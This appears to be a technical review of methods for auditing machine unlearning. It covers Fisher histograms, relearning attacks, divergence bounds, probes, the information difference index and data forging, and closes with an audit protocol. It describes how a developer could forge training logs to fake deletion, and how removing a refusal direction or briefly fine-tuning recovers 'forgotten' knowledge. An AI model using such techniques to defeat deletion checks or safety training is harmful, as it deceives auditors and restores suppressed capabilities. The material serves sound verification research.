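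| Requests | Learning rate | Forget accuracy, unlearned | Forget accuracy, relearned | Retain accuracy, unlearned | Retain accuracy, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3×10⁻⁶ | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 100 | 5×10⁻⁶ | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 6 | 3×10⁻⁵ | 36.3% | 70.5% | 36.1% | 58.7% |
| 100 | 3×10⁻⁵ | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Forget accuracies of 9.1% and 0.0% both look like near-total forgetting, but only the model at 5×10⁻⁶ recovered. The histograms likewise could return to their original state after relearning under moderate settings, but with 100 requests at 3×10⁻⁵ they flattened and shifted permanently towards smaller values, by up to several orders of magnitude in the middle and deep layers. Negative preference optimisation and random labelling moved the histograms less under moderate settings, though extreme settings left lasting shifts in some layers.

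Relearning on the forget set can teach the model the deleted material again, so an accuracy of 80.0%, slightly above the original, does not by itself prove that the information had survived. Xu and colleagues therefore varied the relearning data after 100 requests at 6×10⁻⁶, which had reduced forget accuracy to zero. A tenth of the forget set restored it to 67.3%. An amount of retain-set data equal to the whole forget set restored it to 75.9%, and the same amount of unrelated text restored it to 65.7%. Paraphrased prompts, jailbreaks, worked examples in the prompt and storing the weights at lower precision all left forget accuracy at or near zero.

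The model's recovery after training on unrelated text shows that it had kept a great deal that was not visible in its outputs. It is less clear whether this included information about the forget set. Unlearning had also destroyed accuracy on the retain set, so relearning may mainly have repaired a general ability to predict text. A model retrained without the abstracts and programs in the forget set would also predict many of their words. Without such a model for comparison, the experiment does not separate information kept about the forget set from general ability.

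Xu and colleagues came closest to lasting, targeted forgetting with WAGLE, a method that updates only influential weights. After 50 requests, forget accuracy was 37.8% and retain accuracy was 55.9%. Relearning on retain data raised them only to 46.9% and 58.3%. They call this "seemingly irreversible". The word "seemingly" is appropriate because relearning in this test used none of the forget set, and in their main experiments a tenth of it had been enough to restore performance.

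### What the Fisher histograms add

The histograms show that two models with similarly poor accuracy can be in very different states. The Fisher entries shifted similarly on the retain set and on unrelated text, so the histograms do not show that either model has lost information about the forget set in particular.

An auditor could combine the two comparisons by calculating the ratio of forget-set to retain-set Fisher entries before and after unlearning. If the entries for both sets fall a thousandfold, the ratio stays the same and the drop is not specific to the forget set. The ratio would cancel the effect of damage common to both sets, but it would still depend on how well the model fits each of them.

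Xu and colleagues' theoretical argument that the Fisher value falls is incomplete. They note that a small change in the weights changes each Fisher entry by at most about the same order, and then write the new average as the old one minus an amount of that order. But a change in the weights can raise or lower an entry, so the fall is an experimental finding that does not follow from their argument.

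To summarise the damage in one number, they use a distance between activations, the values that a network's layers compute from a text. For each layer, they find the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most. They then measure how far the average activation has moved in the plane of those directions, and average the distances over the layers. On the forget set, the distance after 100 requests was 11.5 at 5×10⁻⁶ and 133.2 at 3×10⁻⁵, and relearning reduced these to 1.4 and 104.6. The distance can be measured before relearning, so it can be used to predict that recovery will fail. On the retain set, the distances after unlearning were similar, at 8.8 and 121.5, so the distance also mostly reflects general damage.

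The distance has no common scale across models either. After gradient ascent, Qwen3-14B had a distance of 40.4 in one test and recovered to 77.0% forget accuracy. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a distance of 33.9 in another and recovered to only 0.2%. The distance is also measured from the original model, which an unlearned model is supposed to differ from. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* warns that even the distance to a model trained only on the retain set does not show that the information is gone. Xu and colleagues themselves conclude that no single metric can reliably certify lasting unlearning.

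### Why the values fell here but rose in the image experiments

In Becker and Liebig's image experiments, forgetting raised the empirical Fisher, whereas damage to the language models lowered it. The definition of the empirical Fisher suggests possible explanations, but nobody has tested them on both kinds of model.

Each gradient depends on both the model's errors and the logits' sensitivity to the weights. A small image classifier fits its training images almost perfectly, so its squared errors can grow more than a millionfold. A language model, however, already makes many errors on its training text. If Yi-6B's accuracy of 78.9% counts correct next tokens, it gets 21.1% of them wrong. Each wrong prediction has a squared error of at least 0.5, because the correct token cannot have the highest probability. The average squared error is therefore at least 0.105, and since it cannot exceed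 2, it can grow at most 19-fold. A large fall in the logits' sensitivity would outweigh that growth.

Retraining an image classifier also makes it less certain. In *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning*, Foster, Fogarty and colleagues (2024) removed one class from a small CIFAR-10 network, both by retraining and by their own unlearning method. Both methods raised the entropy (uncertainty) of the network's predictions for that class. Less certain predictions would tend to raise both the Fisher matrix and the empirical Fisher, provided the logits remain about as sensitive to the weights.

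Repeated gradient ascent, by contrast, may have made the language model's logits much less sensitive to changes in its weights. Language models normally rescale their activations between layers. If unlearning makes the activations ten times larger, the rescaling shrinks the effect of a given change in the earlier weights to about a tenth, and the squared gradients to about a hundredth. This could happen without the model losing any information about the forget set.

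The two results may also conflict less than they appear to, because a histogram counts every entry equally while the trace depends mostly on the largest ones. Suppose 999 entries fall from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ and one rises from 1 to 2. Almost the whole histogram moves three orders of magnitude to the left, but the trace roughly doubles. Publishing the trace beside the histogram would show whether the results really conflict. Also publishing the average squared error of the predicted probabilities would show how much of any change in the trace came from fit and how much from the sensitivity of the logits.

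## Other measures of what remains after unlearning

A Fisher value depends on both how well a model fits the forget set and how strongly its outputs respond to the weights, so an auditor needs other measurements to interpret it. The auditor can compare the unlearned weights with retrained ones, test what a decoder can read from the network's internal activations, or check the record of how the developer trained and changed the model.

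### The divergence between unlearned and retrained weights

Golatkar and colleagues measure residual information as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of weights after unlearning and after retraining. They prove that this divergence, averaged over possible forget sets, is an upper bound on the mutual information between the unlearned weights and any property of the forget set. The bound applies to every attack, because processing the weights cannot increase the divergence.

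Estimating the divergence directly means training the model many times. Golatkar and colleagues did this for a small logistic regression, with 100 random seeds per distribution, and found that less than one nat remained after unlearning. For neural networks they use an upper bound. With a fixed seed, training on all the data gives weights w, and training on the retain set gives w′. Unlearning changes w to h(w) and adds Gaussian noise with covariance Σ. The reference is w′ with the same kind of noise. For a released set of weights v, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

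½(v − w′)ᵀΣ⁻¹(v − w′) − ½(v − h(w))ᵀΣ⁻¹(v − h(w))

The divergence is the average of this over values of v from the unlearned distribution, which is centred on h(w). With k weights, the second term averages to k/2. The first averages to k/2 plus a term for the distance between the centres, which leaves

½(h(w) − w′)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h(w) − w′)

The average of this over seeds is an upper bound on the full divergence.

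In the example of the five numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the original mean is 4 and the mean retrained without the 10 is 2.5. If the developer leaves the mean at 4 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound is 1.5²/(2 × 0.1²) = 112.5 nats. After exact deletion it is 0. The bound of 112.5 nats agrees with the Fisher information about the deleted number, which was 4. Replacing the 10 with 2.5, a change of 7.5, has the same effect on the mean as deleting it, and ½ × 4 × 7.5² is also 112.5.

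A bound of zero for one forget set is not enough. Subtracting a fixed 1.5 from the original mean also gives 2.5, so the bound is zero. But if the fifth number had been 5, the same subtraction would have given 1.5 instead of 2.5, and the bound would have been 50 nats. An auditor with a single forget set can compute only one term of the average in the theorem.

The bound can also greatly overstate the information. Suppose an attacker knows the other four numbers and believes the missing one came from a normal population with mean 4 and standard deviation 3. If the original mean is released with noise of 0.1, the attacker learns 1.8 nats about the missing number, but the bound, which is the average divergence from the retrained mean, is 22.5 nats.

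Fixing the seed loosens the bound further. If randomness in training shifted both means by the same normally distributed amount, with a standard deviation of 1, the full divergence would be 1.1 nats. The same-seed bound would still be 112.5 nats, which is the relevant value if the attacker knows the seed.

### How Fisher forgetting uses the matrix

Golatkar and colleagues first derived a method that moves the weights towards the minimum of the retain set's loss and then adds noise. A diagonal Fisher matrix was too inaccurate for the move, so the version they call Fisher forgetting skips it (h(w) = w) and only adds noise, using the Fisher matrix only to determine the noise's shape.

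Take one weight with Fisher value F on the retain set. Noise with variance v raises the retain loss by about ½Fv. If the original and retrained weights differ by Δ, the divergence is Δ²/(2v). More noise therefore removes more information but does more damage. Golatkar and colleagues minimise

½Fv + λσ²/(2v)

where σ² is the expected value of Δ² and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for forgetting. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives v = σ√(λ/F). With many weights, Σ is proportional to F⁻¹ᐟ². A weight with a Fisher value of 10,000 gets noise with a tenth of the standard deviation of a weight with a value of 1.

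This use of the matrix is very different from Becker and Liebig's. Here the matrix is computed on the retain set, not the forget set, so a large entry means only that the model's predictions on the retain set depend strongly on that weight. The information comes from the distance between the original and retrained weights.

The derived noise depends on how the developer parameterizes the network. At fixed λ and σ, rescaling a weight so that its values are ten times larger multiplies its contribution to the bound by ten, even if the network still computes the same function. The derivation requires multiplying the noise by F⁻¹ᐟ⁴, but according to the appendix, F⁻¹ᐟ² worked better in the experiments. With F⁻¹ᐟ², the variance is proportional to 1/F, as in the coding argument, and each weight's contribution is proportional to FΔ², which doesn't change with the scale.

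### What a bound of thousands of nats can establish

The table shows results for a small convolutional network. The face dataset has ten celebrities, with about 400 training images each. The original and retrained networks made no errors on the retain set.

| Data removed | Forget error, retrained | Forget error, Fisher forgetting | Retain error, Fisher forgetting | Bound (thousand nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
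| 100 face images | 15.3% | 8.0% | 4.8% | 3.3 |
| All images of one person | 100% | 100% | 3.3% | 13.2 |
| 100 CIFAR-10 images | 19.3% | 23.3% | 8.0% | 33.4 |
| A CIFAR-10 class | 100% | 100% | 2.6% | 458.1 |

For the 100 face images, the bound is 33 nats per image, or about 48 bits. An uncompressed colour image of 32 × 32 pixels takes up about 17,000 nats, so if this forget set is typical, the bound rules out an attacker recovering every pixel of all the images. It doesn't rule out an attacker recovering who was in the dataset, because yes-or-no answers for all 100 images take at most 69 nats, far less than the total bound of 3,300.

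The published values also depend on more than the distance between the weights. Golatkar and colleagues computed the noise separately for the original and retrained networks, so the two covariances differ, which adds terms to the divergence. If the noise variance were twice as large in the unlearned network, each weight would add ½(2 − 1 − ln 2) = 0.15 nats even if it hadn't moved, and a million weights would add about 153,000 nats. Publishing the distance term separately would show how much of each bound comes from it. The number of seeds is also unclear, because the table's caption gives three, but the appendix describes computing the bound with one.

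The bound's main drawback is that it requires retraining to obtain w′, so it is most useful for testing an unlearning method on models small enough to retrain. Golatkar and colleagues found that starting from a pre-trained network greatly improved the bound, because the two training runs had less time to diverge. However, a bound obtained this way does not cover information in the pre-training data.

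### Relearning time and confidence

Golatkar and colleagues also trained each unlearned network on the full original dataset and recorded the first epoch at which the loss fell below a fixed threshold. Two simpler methods, raising the loss on the forget set and giving it random labels, had produced errors close to the retrained network's when removing a class, but the resulting networks relearned the class quickly. The network produced by Fisher forgetting took longer, closer to the retrained network's time, which suggests that Fisher forgetting had removed more information about the class.

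The noise had also worsened the network's performance on the retain set, so general damage may explain some of the delay. An auditor can check this by measuring how long each network takes to learn the same number of new images. Relearning is hard to interpret without a retrained model to compare against, as with the language models that recovered after training on unrelated text.

Comparing the networks' confidence takes only forward passes. A retrained network is less confident about the forget images than about its training images, but its confidence still varies from image to image. Random labelling made nearly all the predictions for the forget images close to uniform. An attacker could use this pattern to pick out the deleted images, which Golatkar and colleagues call the Streisand effect. An average can hide such a pattern, so auditors should compare the full distribution of confidence.

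### What a probe can read from a language model

A network's activations can distinguish forgotten examples even when its outputs do not. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a text belonged to the forget set. These simple classifiers, which take a weighted sum of activations, succeeded after every major unlearning method the paper tested.

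A probe's error rate gives a minimum amount of information. If half the examples belong to the forget set and the probe is wrong 10% of the time, the activations contain at least 0.53 bits about membership. (The inequality printed in the paper is too weak to show this. With two possible labels, its lower limit on the error rate is never above zero.)

Goel and colleagues compare the original and unlearned models to separate what unlearning removed from what it left behind. They split the original model's information about membership into information found only in that model (unlearned knowledge) and information found in both models (residual knowledge). To estimate residual knowledge, they train one probe on each model's final-layer activations, with a penalty for disagreement between the two probes. The estimate is the uncertainty in the labels minus the probes' average loss.

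The test used TOFU, a benchmark of invented author profiles. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Forget quality is TOFU's score for how closely the outputs match a retrained model's. The last column is the sum of the removed and remaining information.

| Method | Forget quality | Removed (bits) | Remaining (bits) | Sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
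| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retraining | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | – |

SimNPO and RMU had almost the same forget quality, but SimNPO left nearly twice as much information as RMU. RMU trains the model's internal activations directly, so one would expect it to do well on a measure based on activations.

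The estimates are inconsistent with each other. By definition, the removed and remaining information add up to the original model's information about membership. All five methods started from the same model, so the sum should be the same in every row, but it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. This spread is larger than the gap in remaining information between any two neighbouring methods. The ranking of gradient ascent and RMU is probably right, but small differences between methods are not reliable.

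The near-zero value for retraining is encouraging but surprising. In the paper's examples, the texts outside the forget set come from the retain set. A retrained model has trained on those texts but not on the forget set, which should make the two groups easier to tell apart. Comparing the forget set with new profiles would be clearer, because the original model would have trained on only one of the two groups and the retrained model on neither.

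Goel and colleagues then tested whether remaining information predicts the success of two attacks. One briefly fine-tunes the model on harmless text, and the other removes an internal direction associated with refusals. Across three model families, the association between remaining information and attack success was 0.45 to 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a strong membership inference attack. They describe these values as correlations in one place and regression coefficients in another. If they are correlations, remaining information accounts for 20% to 50% of the variation in attack success, so it is useful for deciding which models to examine first but can't replace running the attacks.

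A probe can miss information that is present in the activations. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1, with equal signs for forgotten texts and opposite signs for all others. A linear probe can't do better than guessing, but multiplying the two activations identifies every forgotten text. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is a lower bound, so a high value is evidence that unlearning failed, but a value near zero can't serve as the "robust certificate" they suggest elsewhere in the paper. The probes take little computation, but they require access to both models' activations.

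### The information difference index

Jeon and colleagues measure several layers of an image classifier. For each one, they freeze the network up to that layer, replace the later layers with untrained copies, and train these to distinguish the forgotten class from the others. How well this works gives an estimate of the mutual information I between the layer's activations and membership in the forget set. The information difference index combines the layers:

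Σ(I_unlearned − I_retrained) / Σ(I_original − I_retrained)

The index is 1 for the original model and 0 for the retrained one. A negative value means the decoders found less information in the unlearned model than in the retrained one. When only some images from each class are removed, Jeon and colleagues use the forget images' class labels instead of membership in the forget set.

The index detects the trick of changing only the final layer. The earlier layers are still those of the original model, so the index is exactly 1. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, random labelling removed one class almost perfectly as judged by accuracy, but its index was 0.83. The index was 0.94 for SALUN, which fine-tunes only the weights with large gradients on the forget set, and 0.01 for COLA, Jeon and colleagues' own method.

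A separate test supports these results. Jeon and colleagues attached a new classifier to each network's frozen layers and trained it on 2% of the data. The classifier recognised at most 41% of the forgotten class's test images when attached to the retrained network's layers, but over 82% when attached to the layers of networks unlearned with random labelling or SALUN.

The index and membership attacks can give very different results. On ImageNet, fine-tuning only the last few layers of a ResNet-50 gave a membership attack score of 10.2, close to the retrained model's 9.4, but an index of 0.70. An auditor who used only the attack would have approved the model even though its activations still distinguished the forgotten classes well.

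The index is zero for a network retrained without the forgotten class, but for an untrained network it was −1.28 on CIFAR-10 and −2.96 on CIFAR-100. Retraining on the other classes teaches a network features that also help it recognise the missing class, so it separates that class better than an untrained network does. An untrained layer can still preserve nearly all the information in an image, so the index measures what the decoders learn from the activations, which may be much less than the mutual information in its formula.

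Jeon and colleagues suggest using another unlearned model as the reference if no retrained model is available. On CIFAR-100, a network with only its last layers retrained had an index of 0.06 against the fully retrained model, but 0.23 and −0.25 against two substitutes. The order of the methods never changed, but it would stay the same even with a poor substitute, as long as the original model has more information than the reference. This is because the formula subtracts the same reference value from each method's value and divides by the same number.

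The index has other limitations. An excess in one layer can cancel a shortfall in another, so an auditor should publish the value for each layer. As Jeon and colleagues warn, damage to the whole network can also lower the index, so the auditor should report accuracy on the retain set too. Their paper reports how much the index varied between runs of each unlearning method, but not between retrained models, so it's impossible to tell whether 0.01 is meaningfully closer to retraining than −0.06, the value for a competing method called SCRUB.

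Computing the index for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 took 40 to 50 minutes. Jeon and colleagues estimate that using only the last layers and fewer images could reduce this to 3 or 4 minutes.

### The same parameters with or without an example

All these measures examine a finished model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that examining the model cannot prove that a training example was deleted, because a developer could have reached the same parameters with or without it.

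For example, if someone asks the developer to delete the 4 from the five numbers, the remaining numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 10, still have a mean of 4. A developer who does nothing therefore has exactly the parameter that retraining would produce. But anyone who knows that the developer did nothing can still recover the 4 from the mean and the other four numbers.

Each step of training a neural network depends on a batch of examples only through their average gradient, and two different batches can have almost the same average. Suppose a developer has kept a log of every batch and the weights after every step. The developer can replace each batch that contains the deleted example with one that doesn't but has nearly the same average gradient, and leave the logged weights unchanged. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. A verifier who recomputes the steps from the new batches will find only small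 differences, like those that computer hardware normally produces.

Large batches make forging easier. If the gradients of single examples have a total variance of s², the average over b independent examples has a variance of s²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that this average is at least ε away from the expected gradient is at most

s²/(bε²)

With s² = 1, ε = 0.1 and batches of 1,000, this is 0.1. So there is at least an 81% probability that the gradients of two independent batches are both within 0.1 of the expected gradient, and therefore within 0.2 of each other.

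Thudi and colleagues tested forging on a small digit classifier. They drew many random batches without the deleted image and kept the one that best reproduced the recorded step. With batches of 1,000, the recomputed weights typically differed from the recorded ones by about 0.000001. The error stayed below 0.0001 even when all the replacements came from a pool of 1,000 images.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced the parameters, and that an auditor has to check the procedure. Their argument is convincing for definitions that compare two sets of weights, but it is less of a problem for Golatkar and colleagues' definition, which already compares what two procedures produce over many seeds. Thudi and colleagues reply that a developer could match the whole distribution by choosing the replacement batches with suitable probabilities. But that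 changes the training algorithm, so the comparison is no longer with ordinary retraining. Golatkar and colleagues' definition therefore still works if the auditor fixes the retraining algorithm in advance.

### How hard forging is to hide

The later paper *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) disputes how easily a forged log would pass an audit. It measured the differences that arise when someone honestly repeats a training step. The errors from existing forging attacks were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who sets the tolerance to match honest repetition would detect them. Even an error of 0.000001 is too large if honest errors are much smaller. The paper also reports a proof by Baluta and colleagues that existing attacks can't reproduce a step exactly.

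Infinitely many batches may in theory give the same gradient, but a forger needs one that contains valid data, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 255. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) calculates how rare suitable replacements are. Under mild conditions, the volume of data points whose gradient is within ε of a target shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of values in a data point and r is the number of directions in which changing the data barely affects the gradient. With d = 100, r = 2 and ε = 0.01, this factor is 10⁻⁹⁸, ignoring constants. The paper concludes that a forger would need unusual data, which statistical tests on the batches could detect.

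This rarity applies to points drawn at random from a smooth distribution. Real datasets can contain duplicates, and replacing a deleted example with an exact copy produces no error. Whether that counts as forging depends on whether the deletion request covers the copy.

These replies don't offer a way to prove deletion from the final weights alone, because every check they propose needs the training log. *zkUnlearner* (2025) tries to make the unlearning process verifiable and resistant to forging. Its definition of forgery allows the replacement batch to differ in size from the original, since a forger only needs to preserve the deleted data's effect.

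For given weights and a given dataset, the Fisher trace, the efficacy score, a probe and the information difference index have the same values however the developer produced the weights. If a probe separates forgotten texts from new ones much better in the unlearned model than in any retrained model, the developer has probably not removed the forget set's influence. If every test result matches those from retraining, the model is consistent with deletion, but only a record of the process can show that deletion took place.

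### A protocol

1. Fix the reference before measuring anything. Write down the training algorithm, the starting weights, the order of the training stages and the exact retain set. Choose the measures, decoders and Fisher label rule at the same time. Ask the developer for the training log and the unlearning code, and recompute a random selection of steps, with a tolerance based on honest repetitions.

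2. Train and unlearn with several seeds. Score every retrained model in the same way as the unlearned one. If unlearning were exact and the seeds independent, an unlearned model would have the highest score among itself and m retrained models with a probability of only 1/(m + 1). Five retrained models make this one in six, so a highest score is weak evidence of failure. With 19 retrained models it is one in 20. If retraining is too expensive, test the method on a smaller model and state that the result may not carry over.

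3. Add control datasets and control models. Measure new data of the same kind as the forget set, as well as a sample of the retain set. Include a model that should fail, such as the original with only its final layer changed, and an untrained network. A measure that can't distinguish these from the retrained models is not suitable for the audit. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, for example, an attack based on activations had an average success rate of 53% on untrained networks, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points.

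4. Report every measure, including those that disagree. Give the average loss beside the Fisher trace, along with accuracy on the retain set, a probe or the information difference index, a membership attack and the relearning time. If the outputs match retraining but the probe still finds the forget set, the developer has probably only suppressed the answers. If the Fisher trace differs from that of the retrained models but nothing else does, check whether someone has rescaled the weights.
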